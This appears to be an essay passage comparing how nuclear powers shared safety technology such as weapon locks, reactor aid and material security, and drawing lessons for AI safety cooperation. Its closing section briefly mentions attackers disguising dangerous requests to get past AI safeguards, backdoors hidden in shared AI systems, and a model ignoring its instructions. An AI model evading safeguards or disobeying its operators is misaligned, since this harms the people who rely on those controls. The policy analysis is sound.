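A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that stops anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, lists enemy countries, terrorists and rogue American troops among the threats PALs guard against, but says the original concern was America's allies. The United States had placed thousands of weapons in Europe, some on aircraft flown by allied pilots. The Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962) sets out an urgent programme to fit those weapons with locks.

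In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan. He did so partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt something similar. The government kept the designs secret, so the speech could explain why the locks were useful without revealing how to defeat American ones.

The United States had about eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union when it told its rival about locks for nuclear weapons, but its own new land-based missile, Minuteman, didn't have them yet. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that in August 1963 officials were waiting for a feasibility report before deciding whether to add them.

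An unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, so the United States stood to gain from sharing safety technology even if it got nothing in return. The Soviet leadership stood to gain firmer control over its own officers. It is hard to say how much either side gained, because Moscow already kept many warheads in storage away from their missiles and might have developed locks without American prompting.

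In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen. According to Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Chinese scientists asked Agnew for help with permissive action links (PALs), which are designed to prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and he took the request back to Washington. Department of Energy officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty didn't allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

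The legal argument against giving China permissive action links (PALs), which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, looks weak. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to make them, but it counts China as a nuclear-weapon state because China tested a bomb before 1967. American secrecy law may have been a bigger obstacle. By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues thought Russia might have helped China with PALs. If they were right, the American refusal delayed safer Chinese weapons and gave the United States no lasting advantage.

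Pakistan is a harder case because the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state. *The New York Times* reported in November 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its weapons, through measures such as fences, detection equipment and training, but had decided not to share permissive action links (PALs). Pakistani officials also feared that American devices might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. Bucknall and colleagues raise the same concern about backdoors in AI, although in Pakistan's case it was the lagging power that feared the leading one.

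### Reactor safety after Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986 had a dangerous flaw that could speed up the nuclear reaction when the cooling water turned to steam. It also lacked the strong containment building that American power reactors had used since the late 1950s. Soviet designers first gave a large reactor in the Soviet Union full containment in 1980, about 20 years after the Americans.

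After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Soviet engineers made the most urgent changes to the remaining reactors of the same type themselves. They used more highly enriched fuel, added neutron-absorbing material and made the control rods drop faster. At a meeting in Vienna that August, they described the accident in far more detail than Western experts had expected. In 1989 reactor operators from both blocs founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators to review one another's plants and share what they learned from accidents.

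Western countries committed large sums only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In July 1992 the G7 countries agreed on a programme to improve Soviet-designed reactors, and the European Union alone committed about €1.3 billion to nuclear safety in the former Soviet states between 1991 and 2006. The money paid for training simulators, fire protection, better instruments and emergency procedures.

Ding's explanation fits this timing, since upgrading a reactor is complex work and trust had grown. But hostility had also fallen sharply, and that alone might explain the change. The exchanges of the late 1980s are better evidence about rivals, and they consisted mostly of information.

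Western aid to nuclear plants made both sides safer. Fallout from Chernobyl had reached much of Europe, so Western governments were protecting their own people as well as those who lived near the plants. The recipients gained almost nothing of military use, because fire doors and control-room simulators don't help anyone build a warhead.

The donors' main fear was that aid would keep dangerous reactors running. A partly repaired reactor is easier to justify keeping open than an unrepaired one, and repairing it costs much less than replacing the electricity it produces. A similar worry about AI is that sharing a safety method will let a laggard release a system it would otherwise have held back. The donors responded by tying grants from the Nuclear Safety Account, a fund managed by the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, to commitments to close the riskiest reactors or not to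 extend their lives.

The conditions worked best where the donors had something else to offer. Ukraine shut the last Chernobyl reactor in December 2000 under an agreement that promised help with its energy supply. Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia closed their oldest Soviet-designed reactors as part of joining the European Union. Russia, which wasn't joining, extended the lives of several of its own. Safety aid alone may not have been enough, as in the bargain where a leader trades technology for a laggard's restraint.

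### American and Chinese nuclear laboratories

The United States has carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and China about 45. When Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, visited China's weapons laboratories in 1994, he found primitive facilities. He and his colleagues had concluded that Chinese warheads probably lacked one-point safety, which prevents a significant nuclear explosion if a warhead's conventional explosive accidentally detonates at a single point.

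Chinese scientists wanted to collaborate on basic science and were also interested in weapon safety. In July 1994, Washington approved a narrower programme, limited at first to arms control and nonproliferation. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes a review group drawn from six government bodies. Prindle managed the China projects at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory. The United States sent equipment and people but no money.

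The main project was a demonstration of ways to guard and track nuclear material, held near Beijing in the summer of 1998. China supplied the building, the material and the measuring instruments, and the Americans supplied sensors, an alarm computer and software. Better security made theft less likely, which protected China and anyone a thief or terrorist might have attacked.

The United States and China both limited their cooperation. In 1994 the Department of Energy turned down a Chinese request to see the Nevada Test Site, although American scientists had toured China's site four years earlier. Prindle reports that a Chinese institute declined a joint seismic experiment because the data might have revealed the power of past Chinese nuclear tests.

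The United States learned about China's very secretive nuclear programme. On his visit to the test site, for example, Agnew picked up rock samples that American analysts needed to interpret seismic signals from Chinese tests. The American embassy told the laboratories that a 1997 workshop on export controls was its only access to the military side of China's nuclear complex.

The exchanges between China and the American weapons laboratories ended in 1999 over accusations of spying. *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design*, part of a report by a House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox, claims that China stole classified information on seven American warheads, and lists extensive contact with laboratory scientists among China's methods. China then broke off contact, and Congress and American agencies discouraged the laboratories from resuming it.

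Hecker summarises the more moderate view of a panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah. The panel agreed that China had obtained classified information by spying and that this had probably saved it time. But it thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it found no sign that the stolen data had yet modernised China's deployed weapons. It also advised against abandoning scientific contacts.

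The secrets probably didn't leak through the formal programme, because a Chinese informant had revealed the leak in 1995, before the first workshops. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* adds that the programme had elaborate controls from the start. However, this timing doesn't rule out the looser visits of the 1980s as a source, and Hecker and Prindle were both defending work they had helped to run.

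Hecker's account suggests that China made a subtler military gain. He thinks Chinese weapons scientists cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories trained people, organised research and checked computer models against experiments. China later rebuilt its weapons laboratories in a similar way. Rules about classified documents could not have prevented this learning, although most of it probably came through universities, returning scientists and published work.

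Attempts to restart the programme failed over the wording of a letter. In 2004 the general in charge of China's weapons research wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials would accept "legal", but the Bush administration could not agree to "mutually beneficial". Cooperation continued on civilian nuclear security, and the two countries opened a training centre near Beijing in 2016. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) says that competition has since derailed official talks on nuclear security, though experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

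China's weapons laboratories have also worked with Russia's since the early 1990s, mostly on science relevant to weapons, while their programme with the United States had concentrated on guarding material and verifying treaties. Once the laggard has a second supplier, a leader that refuses to share loses some of its influence over what the laggard learns.

### The three cases compared

| | PALs and the Soviet Union | Reactor aid after Chernobyl | US–China laboratories |
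|---|---|---|---|
| Who was ahead | United States, with about eight times as many warheads; its locks were new | Western countries, by about 20 years on containment | United States, with 1,054 tests to about 45 |
| What the sides shared | The purpose and principle of the locks | Accident data, then equipment, training and money | Ways to guard and track nuclear material |
| Risk that fell for the leader | Unauthorised attack | Fallout | Theft and nuclear terrorism |
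| Risk that fell for the laggard | Loss of control over its own weapons | Accidents at home | Theft and nuclear terrorism |
| Laggard's military gain | Possibly safer deployment | Almost none | Little from the projects; perhaps some insight into American methods |
| What the leader feared | Exposing lock designs | Keeping dangerous reactors open | Spying |

Cases in which a leader refused to share are harder to find, because a refusal may leave only a classified memo, while a joint project leaves budgets, reports and memoirs. For example, Hecker's evidence for the Chinese request about PALs is an oral-history interview with Agnew. The known cases therefore probably exaggerate how often leaders share. It is also hard to judge how much harm refusing does, since outsiders can't tell whether a Chinese weapon ever came close to unauthorised use.

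### Whether safer weapons are more usable

A government that trusts its nuclear weapons not to go off by accident, or on a rogue officer's orders, can keep more of them ready to fire, which gives a rival a reason not to help make them safer. Pakistan, for example, has reportedly stored some warheads in pieces or apart from their missiles. Locks might have made its leaders more comfortable assembling the weapons and moving them to the front in a crisis.

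The American record gives this argument some support. Locks on nuclear weapons made it easier for Washington to leave them with allied forces in Europe when members of Congress were alarmed by how loosely the United States controlled them. Accidents reduced readiness. In January 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland and scattered plutonium over the ice, and the United States stopped flying armed bombers on constant alert, though it might have continued the flights if the bombs had been safer.

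But a lock can also make a weapon less usable. A commander who hasn't received the code can't fire, even if the government that should have sent it no longer exists. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that Strategic Air Command disliked this so much that it kept its launch codes at eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, a lagging power could accept a safety device and then make it ineffective.

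Safety features can also reduce performance. Insensitive high explosives are much less likely to go off in a fire or a crash, but they are heavier than ordinary ones of the same power. The United States left them out of the W88, a warhead on its Trident submarine missiles, to save weight.

The usual reply to the usability argument is that an accident would have harmed both sides. This is convincing for an unauthorised launch, which would kill people in the target country and could start a nuclear war. The superpowers recognised this shared danger in September 1971, when each promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use and to warn the other of an accident. The reply is less convincing for accidents like the one at Thule, where most of the harm stayed near the crash.

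If a lock cuts the chance of an unauthorised launch by 90% for each missile on alert, the owner would have to keep about ten times as many missiles on alert to cancel the benefit. Few states could do that. But the lock doesn't prevent deliberate use, and a rival with even twice as many missiles on alert would be more dangerous in a crisis. A leading power that fears a deliberate attack more than an accident could therefore reasonably refuse to share it.

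### How far the cases carry over to AI

Each rival already had nuclear weapons when it received help. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in 1949 and China in 1964. Sharing could affect how safely they kept their weapons and perhaps how many they kept ready, but not who built them first. The leader in an AI race also has to consider whether sharing will help its rival finish first, and these cases provide almost no evidence about that.

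Permissive action links (PALs) were unusually easy to share because the lock is separate from the weapon, so a state can add one without making the bomb more powerful. Some AI safety methods are part of how developers train a model and, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, can also make it more useful. Insensitive high explosives may be a closer comparison. Chinese scientists told Hecker in 1994 that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. According to research he cites by Hui Zhang of Harvard, China tested a device with these explosives in 1996, but the same series of tests also gave China smaller and lighter warheads.

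RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the example of permissive action links (PALs) to warn against improving China's AI capabilities while trying to make its AI safer. It accepts that the United States may want a safer rival for its own protection, but suggests that Washington might do better to avoid technical matters and discuss how to manage risks and report incidents. Reactor aid offers another model, in which the leader shares technical work and asks for limits on the systems the laggard can then run.

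McNaughton could also describe the locks in public without weakening them, because their security depended on the secret codes and hardware. Describing an AI safeguard publicly may weaken it. If a company explains exactly how it detects dangerous requests, attackers can use the explanation to disguise such requests. A leader might have to share the method privately, which requires more of the trust that Ding considers necessary for sharing complex technology.

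The nearest AI equivalent of a PAL would be a control that prevents anyone from running a powerful model without approval. Such a control is relatively separate from the model, and both states could want it for the same reasons they wanted locks on bombs. But a PAL protects against unauthorised use of a weapon that works as intended. Its AI equivalent would not help if an authorised user started a model that then ignored its instructions.
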